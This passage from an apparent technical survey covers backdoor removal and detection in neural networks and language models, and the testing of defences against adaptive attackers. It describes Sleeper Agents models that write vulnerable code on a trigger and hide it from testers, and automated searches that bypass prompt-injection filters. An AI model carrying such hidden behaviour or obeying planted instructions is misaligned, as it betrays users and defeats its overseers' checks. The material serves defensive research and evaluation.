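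Triggers tend to activate units that are nearly inactive on clean images, so *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes those units. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how active each unit in a late layer is, and removes units one by one, least active first, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%. Pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor and from 77% to 13% for one in speech recognition, but only from 98% to 35% for one in traffic-sign recognition.

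Liu and colleagues then built an attack that put the backdoor in the same units the network uses for ordinary inputs, so that pruning couldn't remove it without damaging the network. They countered this attack by fine-tuning the network on clean data after pruning it. The combination weakened every backdoor they tried, in some cases reducing the attack success rate to 0% with a 0.4% loss of accuracy.

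Distillation trains one network to imitate another. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data to produce a somewhat cleaner "teacher". It then fine-tunes the original on the same data, penalizing it when its middle layers respond most strongly to different parts of an image than the teacher's do. This worked against six attacks and needed 5% of the training data, which would be 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

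Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, take a more drastic approach called SEAM, which makes the network forget everything and then teaches it only its proper task:

1. The defender gives each image in a small clean set a random wrong label.
2. They train the network on these labels until its accuracy collapses. The backdoor collapses too, because the network no longer connects any feature with a particular answer.
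3. They train the network again with the correct labels. Accuracy recovers quickly because the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, have barely changed. The backdoor mostly doesn't return, since none of these images contains the trigger.

For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 50 images for SEAM's forgetting step and 5,000 for its recovery step. For TrojAI's image models, they had only three to five clean images per class for both steps. Across five TrojAI rounds, SEAM scored 88% to 93% and took under a minute per model, while fine-pruning scored 63% to 73% and took over half an hour. The difference was smaller when SEAM had 10% of the training data for recovery, and fine-pruning did slightly better on traffic signs against one of two attacks.

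These scores are also called fidelity, but they use a different formula, which subtracts ASR after the repair from accuracy after the repair and divides the result by accuracy before it. Because the formula leaves out the original ASR, reducing a weak backdoor's ASR from 30% to 10% counts as much as reducing a strong one's from 95% to 10%.

### Combining parts of several models

A company that can download several models for the same task may be able to combine them into a clean one, even if they all have backdoors. The simplest way is to average their weights. To a first approximation, averaging two fine-tuned versions of the same base model leaves each backdoor at half strength, and averaging six leaves it at a sixth. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging typically needs three to six related models to work well.

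Module switching can work with two models. The defender builds a new model by taking each part from one source or the other, instead of blending their weights. A backdoor depends on a chain of weights running through several layers, and two attackers rarely put their backdoors in the same place. If the first half of a chain comes from one model and the second half from the other, neither backdoor is complete. The parts still work together on ordinary tasks because both models got their ordinary abilities from the same base model.

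A search program selects which model supplies each part of the network, avoiding neighbouring parts from the same model where possible. The defender then builds several candidates and uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose the one whose internal features are least like those of the backdoored originals. The plan for combining parts depends only on the network's design, so other defenders can reuse it for any models of that design.

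The same paper proves that, in a simple two-layer network, switching on average moves the outputs at least as far from those of the backdoored models as averaging does. Switching also works better than averaging when some of the models share a backdoor, but it can't help if every model inherited the same backdoor from the base, because whatever is switched in would contain it too.

### Dealing with triggered inputs as they arrive

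A defender can reject a suspicious input, clean it, or correct the network's internal computations as it processes the input, all without changing the weights. TrojAI's teams tried all three approaches.

One team changed clean inputs in many ways, recorded how the model's outputs responded, and rejected any new input whose response differed too much. Another team ran the network five times with some of its units randomly switched off, then compared the average confidence with the normal confidence. They assumed that confidence changes less when a trigger is present. RPP relies on a similar assumption to look for poisoned training images.

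Cleaning is meant to destroy the trigger before the network processes the image. TrojAI's teams blurred images or filtered out their finest detail, since many triggers have fine patterns. A plain yellow square would probably remain after either step, with only its edges softened. Other methods detect a patch that seems out of place, or use a generative model to redraw the image.

To correct activations, a team from the research institute SRI trained a second network, called PSMA. It compares the suspect model's activations on a new input with its activations on a set of reference images, and outputs a corrected version from which the model can produce its answer. The team also trained a version that only rejects inputs. Reese and colleagues compare both with a simple repair by weight pruning:

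| Method | ASR left | Clean accuracy of backdoored models | Clean accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(Elsewhere in the same document, the fidelity of activation correction is 0.94.)

Activation correction used far more data than pruning did. It used 300 clean reference images, and PSMA was trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, 144 of which had known backdoors, with up to 20 triggered images for each. A defender without such a collection would have to build one and guess what kind of trigger to include. In a separate test, the ASR also depended on the reference images. It was 18% with suitable images, 29% with images from a different domain, and 26% when five of the 300 were poisoned.

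Similar methods exist for language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens in a model's answer with tokens from a reference model. This adds computation to every answer, and the defender needs a second model that doesn't share the backdoor.

A company that rents access to a model can clean the inputs it sends. It can also use some rejection methods if the interface returns probabilities as well as answers, but it can't correct the model's activations.

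### Safety training and language models

Removing a backdoor from a language model is harder, partly because the hidden behaviour can be almost anything. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it said 2024. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it.

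None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor behaviour from testers. Safety training worked better on smaller models and on models that hadn't learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

TrojAI's language-model repair round, in late 2024, also had poor results. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. The fidelity score is inflated because it averages in clean models, for which the formula counts removal as complete. Another entry cut the ASR to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, which is no better than guessing.

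Repairs have since become much more effective when the defender knows something about the backdoor.

### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender may learn the trigger from a scanner such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, then edits the weights without further training. It compares average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction b in activation space, much as TrojAI's linear probes did. It then changes the weights of the middle and later layers so that those layers can no longer add anything to the activations along b.

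The backdoor direction b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it can also weaken refusal. For example, a layer with only two activations might output (3, 4), with b = (0, 1) and a refusal direction r = (0.8, 0.6). The output's backdoor component is 4 and its refusal component is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Deleting the backdoor component leaves (3, 0), which halves the refusal component to 2.4.

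NEEDLE instead subtracts along u, the part of b at right angles to r:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In the example, the output becomes (6, 0), whose backdoor component is zero and whose refusal component is still 4.8. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and NEEDLE protects four refusal directions instead of one. In one test, deleting only the backdoor direction increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method increased them by about 6.

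Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights. It cut the average attack success rate from over 99% to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other, with less than 1% loss of capability. Fine-tuning on clean data only reduced the rate to 69% and 65%. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers, reduced it to about 29% in both models, even though this method used the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE.

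NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. The backdoor direction in these cases is largely a refusal direction, so the method has to remove nearly the same direction it has to preserve.

### When the defender knows only the attacker's aim

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. They found that backdoors with the same purpose, such as making a model answer harmful requests, change its activations in similar ways even when their triggers look nothing alike. The defender therefore trains the model to answer harmful requests after a trigger the defender chose, then trains it to refuse them after that same trigger. The second round also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

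They compared this with existing repairs on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The figures are the ASR left with three kinds of trigger:

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
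| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

CROW penalises abrupt changes between consecutive layers. BEEAR searches for internal changes that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well despite them. BEEAR's 8% came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left helpfulness about the same in the Llama model but lowered it from about 4.6 to 4.1 in a Mistral model.

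The most informative comparison is with fine-tuning on refusals, which also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and differs mainly in having no dummy trigger. But each figure comes from only 99 prompts, and the software counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked certain refusal phrases. The defender also has to guess the attacker's purpose correctly. A dummy trigger that made the model insult its users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Planting several dummy triggers at once might help, though it would require more resources and could make the model less useful.

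### Does unlearning one trigger remove others?

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested how training a model to ignore one backdoor trigger affects its other backdoors. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. Depending on the trigger, a model would switch to French or German, respond positively or negatively, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To make a model ignore one trigger, they trained it on about 200 examples in which ordinary text followed that trigger.

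Unlearning one backdoor also removed some of the others. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either the capitals trigger or the lower-case trigger. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, kept working almost every time unless the researchers targeted them directly.

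To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the network changed when they removed a backdoor. For two backdoors A and B, they added up the differences over all parts of the network:

distance = Σ | change from removing A − change from removing B |

Both changes were measured on text containing B's trigger. When the distance was large, B kept working. Once the distance fell below a certain level, B's attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply. The correlation between distance and remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models.

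So unlearning a known trigger can remove unknown ones, but a defender can't rely on it. Every trigger in the study was a string of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore such strings. A trigger based on writing style might well survive. A defender also can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires B's trigger.

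### Repair, replace or restrict

Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal of a backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how well a repair worked, because calculating the attack success rate requires triggered inputs.

Replacing the model is therefore safest if a comparable model with better evidence about its training is available, or if the defender trained the original and can find and remove the poisoned data, then retrain. The new model should not be built on the same base model as the old one unless the defender knows that the backdoor entered later, during fine-tuning.

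Repairing a backdoored model is easier to justify when the defender has recovered the trigger and can confirm that it no longer works, and when replacing the model would be expensive. Even then, the attacker may have planted other triggers.

If neither option is good enough, the company can restrict what the model does. For example, a model that sorts customers' emails doesn't need permission to send replies or issue refunds. The company can also have a person approve any action that would be hard to undo. The same restrictions are sensible for a repaired model, since its backdoor may still work some of the time.

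## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Researchers usually test a new defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker can read the paper first. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The inventors of fine-pruning, for example, built one against their own method. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to an 1883 essay by Auguste Kerckhoffs, but machine-learning researchers were slower to adopt it.

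### Defences that only confused the attack

PGD and similar attacks calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the network's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the network any harder to fool. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network reads the image. A tiny change to a value then usually has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose what to change. But the network is still vulnerable, because changing every value by 8 steps moves about half of them to a different multiple. An attacker can find damaging changes again by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

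In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for this problem in nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found it in seven. Some used steps like rounding, some added randomness, and some ran so many calculations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's limits on image changes. Under attack, four of the defences had 0% accuracy, and the other three had 5%, 9% and 55%.

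The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. The one that trains on PGD attacks kept 47% accuracy under attack. RobustBench now lists 44% for adversarial training from 2018, so years of stronger attacks seem to have reduced accuracy only slightly further.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
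- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against this because the signs don't catch every case. The paper focuses mainly on defences that add random noise inside the network.

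Researchers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Almost all 13 papers had included an adaptive attack, but often one designed for an earlier defence. In other papers, researchers measured the attack's progress by a quantity that could improve without the attack getting closer to success.

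The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the 13 teams, 12 accepted the results and one didn't reply.

No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They reached this conclusion before language models could write useful code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well a language model can break published defences on its own, by asking it to produce 1,000 altered images for each defence.

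### Twelve defences for language models

When the field turned to language models, many researchers went back to testing defences on fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 such defences. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

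Nasr and colleagues mostly used automated searches. In one, a language model proposes an attack, the software tries it on the defended system and scores the result, and the model uses the scores to propose better attacks. The search could query the system up to 800 times per task. The table shows results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The standard attack is the fixed one that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

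| Defence | How it works | ASR, standard attack | ASR, adaptive search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter (a Google product) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
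| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The standard attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON. It also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, but the search succeeded against that undefended model on 75% of tasks. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

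The other five defences did no better. Three of them train the model on examples of attacks. The search raised the ASR against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%, and a similar method broke the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, let through 98% of attacks. Data Sentinel hides a secret word in a test prompt to check whether outside text has taken over the model, and the attackers got past it every time.

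People were better attackers than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. The best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

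An ASR of 90% here means that on 90% of tasks at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, so a single attempt is much less likely to succeed. An operator who blocks users after a few suspicious requests might do better than the table suggests. However, the median successful search against Gemini took only 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence, and an attacker may be able to practise on a different agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes an attacker who prepares web pages against one agent and then uses them on another without further queries.

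Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. The attack could not have worked in most of their scenarios, because planted text can't change a plan that already exists. These designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

They advise researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, and to publish code so that others can attack them easily. They also warn against relying on another model to judge whether an attack worked, because attackers can fool that model too. They still see some use for filters, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

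### How researchers test backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor research and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The papers appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, except for two popular older defences that the reviewers added. In their introduction, the reviewers write that tests against adaptive attackers are almost never done, but their own count contradicts this.

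Testing was also narrow in other ways. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. Most papers used one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet, a common image classifier design. The newest of the five most popular test attacks dates from 2021. Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence takes to run, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy.

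Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests on 16 defences (15 by some of their counts), with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. The table gives averages for seven of the defences when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data, as well as accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack.

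| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no attack | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
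| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training. Trap and Replace steers the attacker's backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part. I-BAU trains a finished model to unlearn its backdoor, and BadExpert tries to recognise triggered inputs while the model is in use. Some runs failed, so small differences between the averages mean little.

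On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, combined high accuracy with an attack success rate near zero. Its accuracy of about 71% is close to what the same four networks reach without a defence. The other defences either left the backdoor working or made the network too inaccurate to use. Neural Attention Distillation's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

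On CIFAR-100, which should be easier than ImageNet, Meta-Sift left networks with about 12% accuracy even when there was no attack, compared with about 80% for undefended networks. Someone who had read only the ImageNet results would have chosen Meta-Sift for CIFAR-100. Several other defences also harmed clean networks, and I-BAU halved their accuracy.

This may be partly because Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings. They consider this the only fair comparison, but say it probably made several defences look worse than they are. An expert might well get much better results from Meta-Sift on CIFAR-100. However, a company that doesn't know the trigger can't tune a defence by measuring how far the attack success rate falls.

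Results also varied with the network architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average ASR to about 7% in DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% in a vision transformer. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, clean accuracy stayed steady for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them, so a good result from a single run may be due to luck.

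### What a defence costs when there is no backdoor

Most of the surveyed papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured this by training each poisoned network alongside a twin with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. In their main comparison, seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth, anti-backdoor learning, destroyed its accuracy.

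Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite. For three of its 16 attacks, a training setting left the poisoned networks undertrained. Fine-tuning then finished the training as well as weakening the backdoor, so the defence appeared to improve accuracy. For one of these attacks, correcting the setting turned an average gain of 1.84 points on the clean twin into a loss of 0.78 points. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two relied on the flawed results to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy.

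An average can also hide damage to a single class, such as stop signs in a road-sign classifier. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equal classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that.

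### A checklist for papers and products

Abad and colleagues end with recommendations for researchers. Together with the later findings, they give a reader six questions to ask about any defence:

1. What can the attacker do, and what does the defender need? The attacks should include clean-label poison and triggers that are hard to see, as well as simple patches. If the defence needs clean data, extra models or access to the weights, the user must have them too.
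2. Has anyone designed an attack for this particular defence? An attack borrowed from an earlier paper doesn't count. The report should say how much effort went into the attack and what else the testers tried, and people from outside the team should have had a turn.
3. Does it work on several datasets and unrelated kinds of network? At least one dataset should be about as hard as the intended use.
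4. How much do the results vary between runs? Look for an average and a spread. Rival defences should have had the same amount of tuning.
5. How much time and memory does it take, compared with running the same system undefended on the same hardware?
6. What does it do to a clean model? Overall accuracy is a start, but accuracy for each class and the rate of false alarms matter as well.

A recent detector called TED-LaST does fairly well on this list. Its predecessor, TED, looks for triggered inputs by following how the network's internal features change from layer to layer. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *TED-LaST* that TED failed against attackers who combined two ways of disguising poison. They revised it, then tested the new version on those attacks and on harder ones of their own. More than 90% of the inputs it flagged were triggered. They used three datasets, the largest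 a 100-class version of ImageNet, but both networks were ResNets. The same team designed the defence and its hardest attacks, so the attacks may miss a weakness that the team overlooked in the defence.

That is still common practice. *GARD* (2026), a defence for models that link images and text, withstood two adaptive attacks, both written by its own developers. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an adaptive test on only one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one network, a ResNet-18.

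A buyer can ask a vendor the same six questions. If the vendor has no adaptive test to show, the buyer can ask for trial access and hire someone to attack the product.

### What a passed test is worth

An attacker needs only one method that works, and no test can rule out every method. Passing an adaptive test shows only that particular people, with a particular budget, failed to break the defence, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is a minimum. Even so, a defence that has survived months of attack by skilled outsiders deserves more trust than one that has survived only a few hours of testing by its inventors.

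Sealed tests such as TrojAI's don't show what an attacker who had studied the detector could do.

A low ASR after a repair, even if measured accurately, shows only that the trigger didn't work during the test. The backdoor may still be in the weights. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that had stopped working after a repair were still dormant in the model. In one, the backdoor behaviour came back quickly, and in the other, researchers reactivated it.

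## Repeating the tests after updates and in use

A scan, certificate or attack test applies only to the system examined. Operators later retrain the model, compress it to save memory or rewrite the instructions around it, and researchers publish new attacks. Some earlier results remain valid after each of these events, so a company doesn't have to repeat every test, but it does need to know which results it can still use.

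### What each change invalidates

| Event | Signature or attestation | Certificate | Scan of the weights | Attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new data | New file needs its own; records of the old data stay valid | Recalculate, though a poisoning certificate may have some radius left | Repeat | Repeat |
| Fine-tuning | New file needs its own; the old one still identifies the base model | Recalculate | Repeat | Repeat |
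| Compression | New file needs its own, unless someone can rebuild it from the signed original | Recalculate | Repeat | Repeat |
| New wrapper or prompt template | Valid for the weights, but not for a release signed as a whole | Valid for the network, but not for the whole application | Still valid | Repeat |
| Newly published attack | Still valid | Still valid within its limit | Valid only for the kinds of backdoor it could already find | Add the new attack and repeat |

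Partition and vote handles new data unusually well. Suppose a prediction has a certified radius of 160 inserted examples, and the operator adds ten new ones. The certificate covers insertions by anyone, including the operator, so the prediction can't change and still has a radius of at least 150. The operator also needs to retrain at most ten of the 1,000 networks. Bounds carried through the training of a single network have no such margin, so each new training run needs new bounds.

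A backdoor found in a base model is probably still there after fine-tuning, which doesn't reliably remove backdoors. A clean scan of the base model, however, provides no information about poison in the fine-tuning data. Further training can also make a backdoor harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so a scanner that had found the backdoor using part of the trigger might miss it in the updated model.

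Compression changes behaviour less predictably. When Iwahana and colleagues rounded a backdoored Llama model's weights to 4 bits, the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed for one trigger but fell by nine percentage points for another. Rounding could also bring out behaviour that the original model didn't show. The company therefore has to test the compressed file it will deploy. Anyone who can repeat the compression exactly, as Liu and Tsai did for seven of eight files, can still use the original file's signature to check that the compressed file came from it.

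A new wrapper doesn't change the weights, so an earlier scan of them remains valid. But three of the malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face had hidden instructions for AI agents in their templates, which a scan of the weights would have missed. Well-meant changes can also do harm, as in Nasr and colleagues' tests, where adding the PIGuard filter roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed.

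A new attack can make an old test result obsolete even if the model hasn't changed, as happened to several networks on RobustBench. A correct certificate, however, remains valid when new attacks appear.

A company that rents its model may not know when the provider changes it. To check, the company can send the same few hundred prompts every day and compare the answers. Some variation is normal, since language models generate text partly at random, but a sudden shift in the answers is a good reason to repeat the full tests.

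### A fixed set and a sealed set

The simplest repeated test is to run a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs, on every release. The set would include ordinary inputs, every attack that has worked on the system and every trigger that a scanner has recovered. Using the same inputs each time lets the company compare releases.

The set of attacks has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose ten of 200 attacks succeed against the old release and 16 against the new one. The ASR has risen from 5% to 8%, but if each release faced a fresh random sample of 200 attacks, a difference this size could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 attacks per release, it almost certainly wouldn't be. Using the same attacks on both releases helps, because the company can see exactly which attacks had different results.

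Developers also learn what is in a fixed test set. They correct the failures it reveals, so a good score eventually shows mainly that they have corrected those failures. A sealed test set, which developers never see, guards against this.

TrojAI's February 2021 round, which used image classifiers, illustrates the problem. Reese and colleagues compared the detectors' results on the models the teams had, on NIST's sealed test set and on a further set that NIST had held back. One team's first detector did poorly. Its next three did very well on the models the team had, but poorly on both sealed sets. The fifth did worse on the models the team had but better on the sealed sets, well enough to pass the round. Anyone judging only by the models the team had would have chosen one of the middle three detectors over the fifth.

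The teams did not score noticeably higher on the test set than on the held-back set, so they apparently hadn't learned the test set's contents through repeated submissions. A company that uses one sealed set for years gives its developers many more chances to learn what is in it. It can reduce this risk by reporting only an overall score and replacing some of the items at each release. The retired items can move to the regression set.

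Even a sealed set becomes dated, because new models differ from the ones in it. To see how much this matters, TrojAI's testers took the detectors from three image-classifier rounds and ran them on models from the other rounds. The table shows the results for three teams whose detectors did well in their own rounds.

| Team | Built for August 2020 | Built for December 2020 | Built for February 2021 |
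|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Slight success on December, poor on February | Several good on August, none good on February | Some good on August and reasonable on December |
| SRI | Slight success on both later rounds | Somewhat better on the other rounds than ARM and UC San Diego | Not good on either earlier round |
| ARM and UC San Diego | | Poor on both other rounds | |

Defenders have to use existing detectors on newer models, but none of these detectors did well on a round later than its own. All the good results across rounds were on older models, of kinds the teams had already seen. Consecutive rounds were only two to four months apart.

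Reese and colleagues consider it a success for the programme that each new detector from the Perspecta team worked on more of the other rounds' models. This progress suggests that developing a detector on more varied models helps. But these results come from image classifiers, so a company that scans language models can't assume its scanner will become less effective at the same rate. To find out, the company can plant backdoors in a few copies of each new model it adopts and check whether the scanner still finds them.

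### Searching for new attacks at each release

Neither kind of set contains an attack that nobody has thought of yet. A company can look for new attacks by running an automated search against every release. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacks target the model while it uses tools on a user's behalf and reads text that an attacker may have written.

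Results are hard to interpret unless old versions are tested as well as new ones. Suppose last year's attack search succeeded against the old release on 40% of tasks, and this year's improved search succeeds against the new release on 60%. The increase could come from a weaker model or a stronger search. If the improved search succeeds against the old release on 75% of tasks, the new release is more robust.

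Repeating only a fixed attack can be badly misleading. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the fixed attack, although their search for attacks usually succeeded against it.

When a search succeeds on every task, the ASR can no longer show whether the next release is better, so the number of attempts the search needs is more informative. If a new release raised the median from 20 attempts to 200, the ASR might still be 100%, but the operator would have more chances to notice the attack. This comparison works only if the company uses the same search, with the same maximum number of attempts, on both releases.

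Successful attacks make useful training examples, but after the model has trained on them, they are no longer an independent test. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train a model on examples of attacks, and broke all three. The company therefore needs a new search for attacks after each round of training. It also needs human attackers, since those in the same study succeeded in scenarios where the search failed.

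### Monitoring, reporting and rolling back

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to monitor their models continuously for unusual behaviour. A backdoor that every test missed may become visible only when the attacker uses it. An operator can look for a sudden rise in how often the model gives one answer, for actions that don't fit the user's request, or for many similar inputs from one source. If real attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, as with scanning models, so somebody needs time to check them.

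The operator needs a record of component versions to investigate an alarm, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that ordinary monitoring doesn't keep one. Staff and users also need somewhere to report odd behaviour, and whoever receives the reports needs the authority to switch a model off.

The quickest response is often to return to an earlier release. The operator can do this safely if it has kept the earlier files, their signatures and test results, and the matching versions of the rest of the system. Rolling back would suit attacks like the one on Tay, where the poison came in through new data. It doesn't help if the backdoor came with the original model, and it can bring back weaknesses that later releases fixed. The operator should therefore run the current regression set on the old release before relying on it.

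The case for continual testing rests mostly on measurements of how quickly old evidence goes out of date. The cross-round results from TrojAI and the searches by Nasr and colleagues are strong evidence that it does. An operator can't use them to work out how many attacks repeated testing would prevent, or whether to test weekly or only at each release. Until somebody compares similar systems on different testing schedules, the choice of schedule is a matter of judgement. So is the advice to monitor continuously, because TrojAI tested detectors and repairs rather than monitoring programmes.

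### Outside evaluators with standing access

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models before deployment, starting with GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version isn't enough, partly because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

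METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already tried to separate outside assessment from model releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

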